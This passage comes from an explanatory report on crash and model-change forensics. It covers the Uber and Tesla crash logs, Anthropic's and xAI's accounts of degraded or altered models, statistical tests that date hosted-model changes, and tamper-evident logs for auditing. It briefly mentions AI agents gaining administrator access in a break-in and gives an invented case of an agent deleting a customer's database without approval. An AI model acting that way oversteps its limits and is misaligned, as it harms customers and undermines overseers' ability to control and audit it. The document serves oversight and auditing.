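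This arrangement gave investigators access to people who understood the system, but it also let Uber take part in an investigation of itself. Two things reduced the risk that Uber would mislead investigators. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so Uber had less reason to withhold information. Volvo also had a reason to object if Uber's account was wrong, because Uber's system had replaced Volvo's own.

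The first published account was less exact than the final one. According to Urbanism Next's summary, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the NTSB at first put the detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The NTSB also repeated Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The final report describes a more complicated rule, under which the car could brake fairly hard, but only after a delay and only to prevent a crash.

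Investigators could check Uber's log in several ways. Many cars have *event recorders*, which save a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules saved 8 to 15 seconds, and their record of the car's motion agreed with Uber's.

Recorders of this kind are less suited to crashes with pedestrians. The Volvo's airbag system registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost 7 mph within a second, but Uber's log shows that the car had lost only about 2 mph by 0.7 seconds after impact. The airbag system did register violent motion 1.7 seconds after impact, which it classed as a possible departure from the road. Investigators attributed the motion to a second contact with the woman.

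Video from two forward-facing cameras provided another check. One camera belonged to the driving system and the other to a separate monitoring device that Uber had installed, and both showed the woman about two seconds before impact. Marks from both bicycle tyres on the front bumper fit the footage, in which the car hits her from the side. But the footage made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV slowly towards the scene could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. An investigator who trusted the video might have concluded that nobody could have seen the woman in time.

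The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and the inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. These records are helpful because Uber had an interest in blaming the operator, while the streaming companies had no stake in the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

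None of these checks covered the classifications. If someone at Uber had changed "vehicle" to "unknown" in one row, neither Volvo's modules nor the video would have revealed it. The strongest reason to believe the classifications is that they were so embarrassing for Uber. A company doctoring its log would hardly have left in six seconds of inconsistent classifications of a woman with a bicycle.

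### The missing Tesla snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he looked away to find a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked vehicle and struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

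When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs data from the cameras and the driving software into a file called a *snapshot* and tries to send it to Tesla over the mobile network. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the system detected and planned. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* reports that the car deletes its own copy after a successful upload. This saves space but leaves Tesla with the only intact copy.

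The Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui found from court documents that Tesla's servers received the snapshot from the Key Largo crash and confirmed receipt within moments, and that the car then "unlinked" its copy (*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*). Unlinking removes a computer's reference to a file but leaves the contents in storage until something overwrites them.

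The Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers: the media unit, which runs the centre screen, and the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. About two months after the crash, an investigator took both to a Tesla service centre on a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician there copied what he could from the media unit and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit.

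Switching the unit on was risky because it could start software updates and other automatic processes that might overwrite the snapshot. It also left an error in the chain of custody. The technician's account of how he had handled the evidence was wrong, and correcting it required data from the device.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a dispute over crash data that the plaintiffs began requesting from Tesla in May 2023. Tesla found forward-facing video and some diagnostic logs. It also searched its index for the car's computer and for the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

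In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed this, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for examining it. After a joint inspection on 30 October, Tesla recovered more logs from the media unit but still did not produce the snapshot. The hacker worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's storage. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot and made their own video of the crash.

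Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its own servers all along. Its lawyer Joel Smith told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had not acted improperly. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it helped Tesla's case by showing that the driver had time to react.

It is still unclear what happened on Tesla's servers. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, a manager on the Autopilot team, thought someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident but could not explain how or why. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data throughout. The packed snapshot and its index entries may have disappeared while the files Tesla's system had unpacked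 from it stayed on other servers.

### What the judge and jury made of it

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding and trying to destroy the data. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour on the whole case, or at least on whether Autopilot was defective. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence of intent. Because the plaintiffs by then had the data and three months to prepare for trial, she instead ordered Tesla to pay the costs of the dispute.

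Both sides used the recovered snapshot at trial, which established what the system had detected and when, but not who was responsible. In the video that jurors saw, the system detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph the car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs had argued earlier that other logs, which Tesla produced late, showed the car's radar picking up the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away. Tesla argued that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and given no warning.

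Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury put Tesla's share of the responsibility at 33%. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that cover-up accusations had inflamed the jury. It quoted the plaintiffs' main expert, who had told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data. That is her interpretation, not the jury's stated reason, and the jury also heard about Elon Musk's statements and earlier crashes. Still, Tesla's handling of the data may well have cost it more than anything the data showed.

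Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida's attorney general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending.

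### What the second records changed

The Key Largo jury saw the snapshot because a copy existed outside Tesla's control. The plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without it. The copy survived only because the Highway Patrol had kept a computer for five years and nothing had overwritten the file, which the car had marked for deletion. The hacker told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

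But the recovered snapshot was a second copy of the same record. If the car's software had written something false, both copies would have contained it. Volvo's modules in Tempe were separate recorders made by another company, so investigators could have used them to detect a false speed in Uber's log, but the modules recorded only the car's motion. An investigator would ideally have both a copy of the full record that the maker cannot alter and an independent recorder to check it against.

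The second record made less difference in Tempe because Uber had already supplied the main one. Without Volvo's modules and the streaming records, the NTSB would still have had the table but would have had to rely much more on Uber's word.

### Training is missing from both records

A crash log records what a driving system detected and did, but not the examples developers used to train it, so the first failure in Tempe is only partly explained. NTSB says the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because Uber had not accounted for people crossing away from crosswalks. That explains why the software did not predict that she would cross, but not why it classified her as a vehicle and then a bicycle, since NTSB states in the same report that the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. Uber may have trained it on too few people pushing bicycles at night, or the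 fault may have been in how it combined its sensors, but the table doesn't show which.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that this newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. If so, the sensors had captured enough to detect her in time, and the fault was in the software. But Uber had changed many things by then, so the test could not identify which change made the difference. It also could not show when the fault first appeared. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the same fault may have been present on any number of those trips.

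According to Tesla, the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, no camera monitored the driver, and the car did not stop for stop signs or objects outside its lane. Jurors could judge all three without knowing how Tesla had trained the software. The snapshot shows the car detecting a pedestrian and still planning a path through the parked vehicle beside her. To find out whether training was to blame, an investigator would need Tesla's training data and earlier versions of the software.

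## Finding when a hosted model changed

The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case could recover the missing snapshot because the car's computer still held a copy. Someone who uses a *hosted model*, which runs on a company's servers, has no such device to examine. The company can change the weights, the settings, the system prompt or the serving software (the programs that run the model and deliver its answers) without telling anyone. Users may notice that the answers have got worse, but they can't see what changed or when. An investigator can date the change only from the company's own account or from tests that outsiders were already running at the time.

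### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and published its findings on 17 September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three faults in the serving systems:

| Fault | Start (2025) | Share of requests affected | End |
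|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers occasionally produced stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| The software that picks each token sometimes dropped the most likely one | 25 or 26 August | Not published | From 4 September, model by model |

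Anthropic dates the second and third faults from particular software deployments. It doesn't explain how it dated the first, although the exact shares of misrouted requests it reports suggest that engineers counted them in a log. Readers can't see the deployment records or any such log. They also can't tell whether the third fault began on 25 or 26 August, because Anthropic gives both dates.

The third fault also predates the harm it caused, which began in August 2025. In December 2024, engineers noticed that some servers dropped the most likely token when the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, was zero, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic gives no date for the hidden bug.

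The diagnosis was slow partly because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. With the routing fault, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so some users had serious trouble while others had none. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, 24 days after the fault began, but engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

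Anthropic's evaluations were also too noisy to detect the faults. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions and a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. Luck alone will typically move its score by about nine questions from one run to the next, while a fault in 0.8% of requests will affect about four. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which also hid the damage.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked examples they could use to reproduce the faults. The third fault was hard to reproduce even with examples, because it came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on.

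Outages are much easier to date than drops in answer quality, because a failed request produces an error that software can count and a poor answer produces no such error. OpenAI (2026) dated one outage to between about 1:59 and 2:50 a.m. on 25 July 2026, and a second to later that morning.

### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic investigated another decline the following spring, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code, and again found three causes (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). On 4 March the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. It undid these changes on 7, 10 and 20 April, so only the first two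 overlapped.

Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the second problem, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. For the prompt change, Anthropic has good evidence of cause as well as timing. Its engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and reran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. When users of OpenAI's coding agent reported a similar decline, OpenAI planned to put all its employees on the same setup as its customers, according to its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

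One customer, Stella Laurenzo, had already tried to date the Claude Code decline from outside by analysing 6,852 session files (InfoQ, 2026). The analysis, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, links the decline to a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. A report of worse quality came on 8 March, the day the share of hidden reasoning passed half. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the feature affected only the display. If so, the feature did not cause the decline, even though the dates matched precisely.

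The same files show an earlier change. The agent read 5.2 files for every edit in the week of 9 February but only 2.8 the week after, well before the first change in Anthropic's account. Cherny says Anthropic began letting its new model decide how long to reason on 9 February, which might explain the drop. But the user's work was changing too. By early March the user had gone from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The user also says Claude deleted the January logs, which held much of the earlier work for comparison. Session files like these are good evidence that the agent behaved differently, but they aren't enough to separate a change in the model from a change in the work.

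A company can edit its postmortem after publishing it. The web page of the 2026 update lists a modification date of 18 October, six months after publication. That may only reflect a new page layout, but an investigator who relies on the update's dates should check them against a copy saved in April. Sources also differ slightly on the dates, with Cherny putting the first change on 3 March rather than 4 March.

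### The change to Grok's prompt

xAI gave a much more exact time for the edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, the company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May 2025 at "approximately 3:15 AM PST". Software that tracks edits to text normally saves the time of each one. xAI presumably took the time from such a record, but its statement did not include one.

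Even this time is ambiguous by an hour. California is on daylight time in May, so 3:15 a.m. local time would be 10:15 UTC, but 3:15 a.m. Pacific Standard Time would be 11:15 UTC.

Outsiders could check part of the account because Grok's replies on X are public and timestamped. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one off-topic reply, to a question about a baseball player. The earliest surviving off-topic reply proves that the fault had begun by then. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted, so the fault may have begun earlier.

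Nobody outside xAI could check who made the edit or how that person got around the company's required review of prompt changes. Gizmodo noted that xAI had not said who made the edit, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported the company's claim that someone had circumvented the review. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

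This was the second such incident in about three months. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok censored some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of edits. Outsiders can now see when xAI publishes a new prompt, but they can't tell whether Grok is running it.

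### Comparing answers from two dates

Outsiders can date a change without the company's help if they start collecting answers before it happens. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same set of prompts to the model on two dates and saves the answers. Because answers vary from run to run, the test estimates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

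It first measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

*D* = (average similarity among the earlier answers) + (average similarity among the later answers) − 2 × (average similarity between earlier and later answers)

If the model has not changed, *D* should be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 12, 14 and 11, which gives *D* = 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the splits give 4 or more, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

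Gao and colleagues tested this method on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and had the model continue each one about ten times, for up to 50 tokens, so each side of the comparison had 250 answers. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Across models and types of alteration, the median detection rate was 77.4%, but rates varied a lot. The table gives their results for two versions of Meta's Llama model. *Quantisation* means storing the weights less precisely to save money, and a *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the text.

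| Alteration | Detected, Llama 3 8B | Detected, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 93% | 100% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 79% | 8% |

The 8% in the last row is barely above the false alarm rate. The test did better when the provider swapped in a different model. It detected about three in four swaps between closely related Llama models and all of the other swaps.

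The researchers then tested 31 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers offer a model, in the summer of 2024. The answers from eleven of them differed from those of Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose endpoints all passed. The test compared the endpoints with Meta's weights, not with earlier samples, so it can't show when a provider's version became different. Because of usage limits, the researchers also had to collect some samples over several days or weeks. For one endpoint that failed, at the provider Groq, they collected the Wikipedia answers between 2 and 24 August. If Groq changed the model during that time, the sample mixes answers from before and after the change.

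Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, and warns that a pass does not certify that the reseller is serving the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a more sensitive test, but the tester has to run an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which rules out models whose weights are secret.

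### Tracking token probabilities

Sampling hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. The probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone, so a tester needs far fewer requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They average the logarithm of each token's probability over a set of readings, do the same for a later set, and measure how far apart the averages are.

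They compared the methods on models with deliberately small alterations, using a score where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. At the prices they assumed, an hourly check with their method would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, comparing each set of 24 readings with the next 24, and found 37 suspected changes. It had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 37 were real, though the team set a strict threshold. The method also works only where providers return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, 23% of the endpoints the team could reach did so.

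Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without using the model's token probabilities. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero a model nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences change which of the two tokens it outputs. Even a small change to the model tends to make one token clearly more likely, so the other stops appearing.

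They sent up to five such prompts, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to a completely different one on 29 January. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after, so they would not have counted a change as brief as the Grok incident.

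### How closely a test can date a change

In an invented example, an accounting firm uses a hosted model to read invoices. It tests the model on Monday 1 June 2026 to collect reference answers, and repeats the test every Monday at 09:00. The test on 8 June finds no difference, and the test on 15 June finds a clear one. On Wednesday 10 June the model misread an invoice and the firm overpaid a supplier.

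If both results are right, the model changed sometime in the 168 hours between the tests. The firm can't tell whether it changed before or after the overpayment. Collecting more answers each Monday would make the firm more certain that the model had changed, but wouldn't narrow down when.

The 8 June result may also be wrong. Suppose the test detects 77.4% of changes, its misses are independent, and the model was equally likely to change in either week. A change in the second week would produce the observed results with probability 0.774. A change in the first week would produce them only if the first test missed it and the second caught it, with probability 0.226 × 0.774, or about 0.175. The chance that the change came in the first week is therefore 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.774), or about 18%.

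Testing more often narrows the window in which the change could have happened but produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year and hourly tests about 438. Monitoring systems therefore require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which delays the alarm when the model does change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this trade-off formally.

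Leshin, Shah and colleagues measured this delay in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). Their monitor sends 800 short requests per round and adds up the evidence from successive rounds. With hourly rounds, it detected four of five kinds of change in the next round, but it took 18 rounds to detect the fifth, a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. An investigator who took the time of that alarm as the onset would have dated the change about 18 hours late, or three days late with a round every four hours.

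Even frequent tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault began, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two bad ones. Someone sending 15 requests a day would have had roughly an 11% chance of hitting the fault at least once in a day.

### Why a date does not identify the cause

The tests react to anything that shifts a model's probabilities, which can include new weights, quantisation, an edited prompt or a different type of chip. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Without that reply, an outsider might well have suspected new weights.

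The pattern of a change sometimes hints at its cause. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text. If several companies host the same model and only one of them changes, the cause is most likely in that company's own systems. But some endpoints are never stable enough to reason about this way. At the provider DeepInfra, nearly every round of testing in November 2025 set off a new alarm.

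The test also has to reach the model through the same product or API as the people who had the problem. Anthropic found that the three changes of 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not its API, which developers connect to directly. A monitor working correctly on the API could therefore have found nothing that spring while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

A date gives an investigator a short list of questions for the company. The accounting firm could ask its provider for a list of every change made to the weights, prompts, settings and serving software between 1 and 15 June. The provider could then undo those changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. If the weights are suspect, the provider could replay logged requests on a preserved copy or search saved checkpoints for the first one with the fault.

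## Logs that reveal later alteration

The accounting firm's provider can hand over its change log, but nothing stops it from editing the log first. Suppose the provider switched to cheaper, less precise weights at 08:30 on 10 June, and the firm overpaid its supplier at 11:00. If the provider changes the date of the switch in the log to 11 June, the switch appears to have come too late to cause the overpayment.

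Cryptographers have designed logs that reveal later edits. These logs take little computing power to run, but they all depend on an outsider who holds something from before the edit, such as a short summary of the log.

### Linked timestamps

A dishonest or bribed timestamping service can sign a false date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes making this harder by including part of each customer's request in the next customer's certificate.

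When customer number *n* sends the hash of a document, *yₙ*, the service returns a signed certificate:

*Cₙ* = (*n*, *tₙ*, *idₙ*, *yₙ*, *Lₙ*)

Here *tₙ* is the time, *idₙ* identifies the customer and *Lₙ* is the link. The link contains the time, customer ID and document hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous link. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones, so the series is a *hash chain*. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the earlier customer who sent it.

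Anyone who doubts a date can ask the next customer for their certificate, check that it contains the disputed hash, and continue down the chain. The service can't back-date a document because other people already hold the certificates from the earlier date, and it can't post-date one because the certificate would have to include requests that haven't arrived yet. It could still fake a long run of certificates for colluding customers and hope that the checker gives up before reaching the end.

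Publishing the chain's latest hash makes it much harder to rewrite old entries. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Surety's *Our Technology* says the company publishes a summary hash in The New York Times every week. A forger who rewrote an old entry would also have to replace the copies of that newspaper held in libraries, because the printed hash would no longer match.

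A timestamp gives only the latest date at which a document could have been written. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a document must report something nobody could have predicted to establish the earliest date. An AI company could start each day's log with a hash from that morning's newspaper and have the last hash in the chain timestamped that evening. Every link in between depends on the morning's hash, so the company must have computed the whole chain that day, although it could still have made up the events.

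### Erasing the key after each entry

An intruder who takes over a computer can usually edit the log stored on it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the entries written before the takeover:

1. Before logging starts, the computer and a trusted outside machine share a secret key.
2. For each new entry, the computer uses the key to calculate a code that covers this entry and all the earlier ones.
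3. The computer then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the key for entry 300, because nobody can run a hash backwards. Any replacement for entry 300 will therefore fail the check. The outside machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and test every entry. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*, or *forward integrity* when it applies to logs. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define it formally.

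Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder has taken over a computer, the intruder controls what it logs. Their method can reveal that entries are missing but can't stop the intruder from deleting them. Preventing deletion would require write-once storage or a paper printout. They also say that a computer with a fast, secure and permanent connection to a trusted machine should simply send each entry there as it writes it.

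Forward security helps when an AI agent becomes an administrator halfway through a run, as agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, because the record of its earlier actions stays protected. It is of little use against the company that owns the computer, which can copy the first key before logging starts, calculate all the later keys and rewrite the log from the beginning.

### An eight-entry Merkle tree

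In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume instead that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start. Outsiders collect a short commitment each time the log grows, then ask for proof that the log still matches it. With a simple hash chain, proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB. Their prototype uses a *Merkle tree* and needs 3 KB.

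A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left. Suppose the provider's change log has eight entries, and entry 5 is the switch to cheaper weights. H5 is the hash of entry 5, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together, and so on:

| Level | Hashes | Changes if someone edits entry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H5 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H56 |
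| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H5678 |
| All eight | Root | Root |

Editing entry 5 changes four of the fifteen hashes, including the root, so the firm can detect the edit if it already holds the original root.

The firm can also check entry 5 without seeing the rest of the log, which may concern other customers. The provider sends the entry with three hashes: H6, H78 and H1234. The firm then does the following:

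1. It hashes entry 5 to get H5, and combines this with H6 to get H56.
2. It combines H56 with H78 to get H5678.
3. It combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root it holds.

If the provider has changed the date in entry 5, the result won't match. To make it match, the provider would have to find other data with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hashing method.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight entries (2³) needs three hashes, and one for a log of a million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes.

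Crosby and Wallach also show how a company can delete old entries under an agreed policy and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would help an AI company whose privacy rules require it to erase old conversations, though an investigator could no longer read them.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The root also changes whenever the provider adds an entry, so a new root isn't by itself a sign of tampering. Suppose the provider sends the firm the root of the first six entries on 12 June and the root of all eight on 15 June. The firm wants to know whether the first six have changed.

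The provider answers with a *consistency proof*, made up here of H1234, H56 and H78. The firm combines H1234 and H56, which should give the root from 12 June. It then combines H56 and H78 to get H5678, and combines H1234 with that result, which should give the root from 15 June. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so if both results match, the first six entries haven't changed. If the provider had edited entry 5 on 13 June, it could not have found three hashes that pass both tests.

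The firm has to keep the old root and ask for the proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and that a provider can safely alter entries if it knows nobody will check the roots that cover them. They want customers to pass each root to independent auditors as soon as they receive it, which also prevents a customer from later helping the provider change the record.

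### Why outside witnesses are needed

A dishonest provider could keep two logs from the start, showing the regulator one that dates the switch to 10 June and the firm one that dates it to 11 June. The provider only adds entries to each log, so every proof the regulator or the firm requests will be valid. They will discover the deception only if they compare roots.

The web has a large system of logs that guards against this. Browsers rely on certificates to check that they have reached a genuine website, so someone with a wrongly issued certificate could impersonate a bank. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, public logs record certificates so that website owners can look for any they didn't request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp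 for a certificate can later demand proof that the log includes it. If the log can't provide that proof, the failure is evidence against its operator. An earlier IETF draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, says that comparing roots and consistency proofs also exposes a log that shows different people different things.

A *witness* is an outside organisation that makes this comparison routinely. It keeps the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one, but it doesn't need to read any entries. If the firm and the regulator accept only roots that the witness has signed, the provider can't show them different logs unless the witness signs a root for each.

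Using several witnesses makes that less likely. If there are five witnesses and each root needs four signatures, any two groups of four signers share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar scheme in 1991, in which the document's hash selects at random the people who must sign the timestamp. A forger would have to keep altering the document until the hash happened to select only accomplices. If half of all possible signers are dishonest and each document needs 40 signatures, this would take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts on average.

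Companies can also act as witnesses for each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that two computers each record the current hash of the other's log in their own. If the accounting firm and its provider did this every day, the provider couldn't rewrite its log for June without contradicting the hashes in the firm's log.

Certificate logs are easier to check than AI logs. They are public, and a website's owner knows which certificates it requested. An AI company's log contains private conversations and trade secrets, so a witness would see only roots and couldn't notice a missing entry. Customers who kept a signed receipt for each request could notice one. But for internal events, such as a test run or a change of weights, there may be no outsider who knows that an entry should exist.

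### What an hourly commitment leaves exposed

In another invented example, a software company sends the root of its agents' log to a witness every hour.

| Time | Event | Can the company still change entry 4,120 unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The witness receives the root of entries 1 to 4,000 | Not yet written |
| 14:10 | An agent deletes a customer's database without approval, and the log records this as entry 4,120 | Yes |
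| 14:40 | An engineer edits the entry to say that the customer approved, and recalculates the hashes | Yes |
| 15:00 | The witness receives the root of entries 1 to 4,300 | No |
| 16:00 | The customer complains and receives the edited entry with a valid proof | No |

The 14:00 root doesn't cover entry 4,120, so it can't reveal the edit. The 15:00 root covers only the false version, so if the engineer confessed at 17:00 and restored the original entry, the log would fail its next check.

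If the company had sent a root every minute, the engineer would have had until 14:11 at most to alter the log undetected. But a shorter interval can't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or supply one that the software never wrote, like the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's transcripts. The company could also hold back the 15:00 root until the engineer had finished and blame a network fault, though a witness that expects a root every hour can record that this one came late.

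### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a log of this kind for AI agents (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). For each action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules the proposal was checked against, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent had retrieved, the software versions involved, and any other agent that had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which they consider too unstable and sensitive to log. Such a log of the Hugging Face break-in would have shown the commands but not the reasoning from which Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives.

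The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous combined hash and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If a company deletes a whole batch, the next published hash no longer matches the remaining records. The events stay private and encrypted, and the company can give an auditor the keys to individual events.

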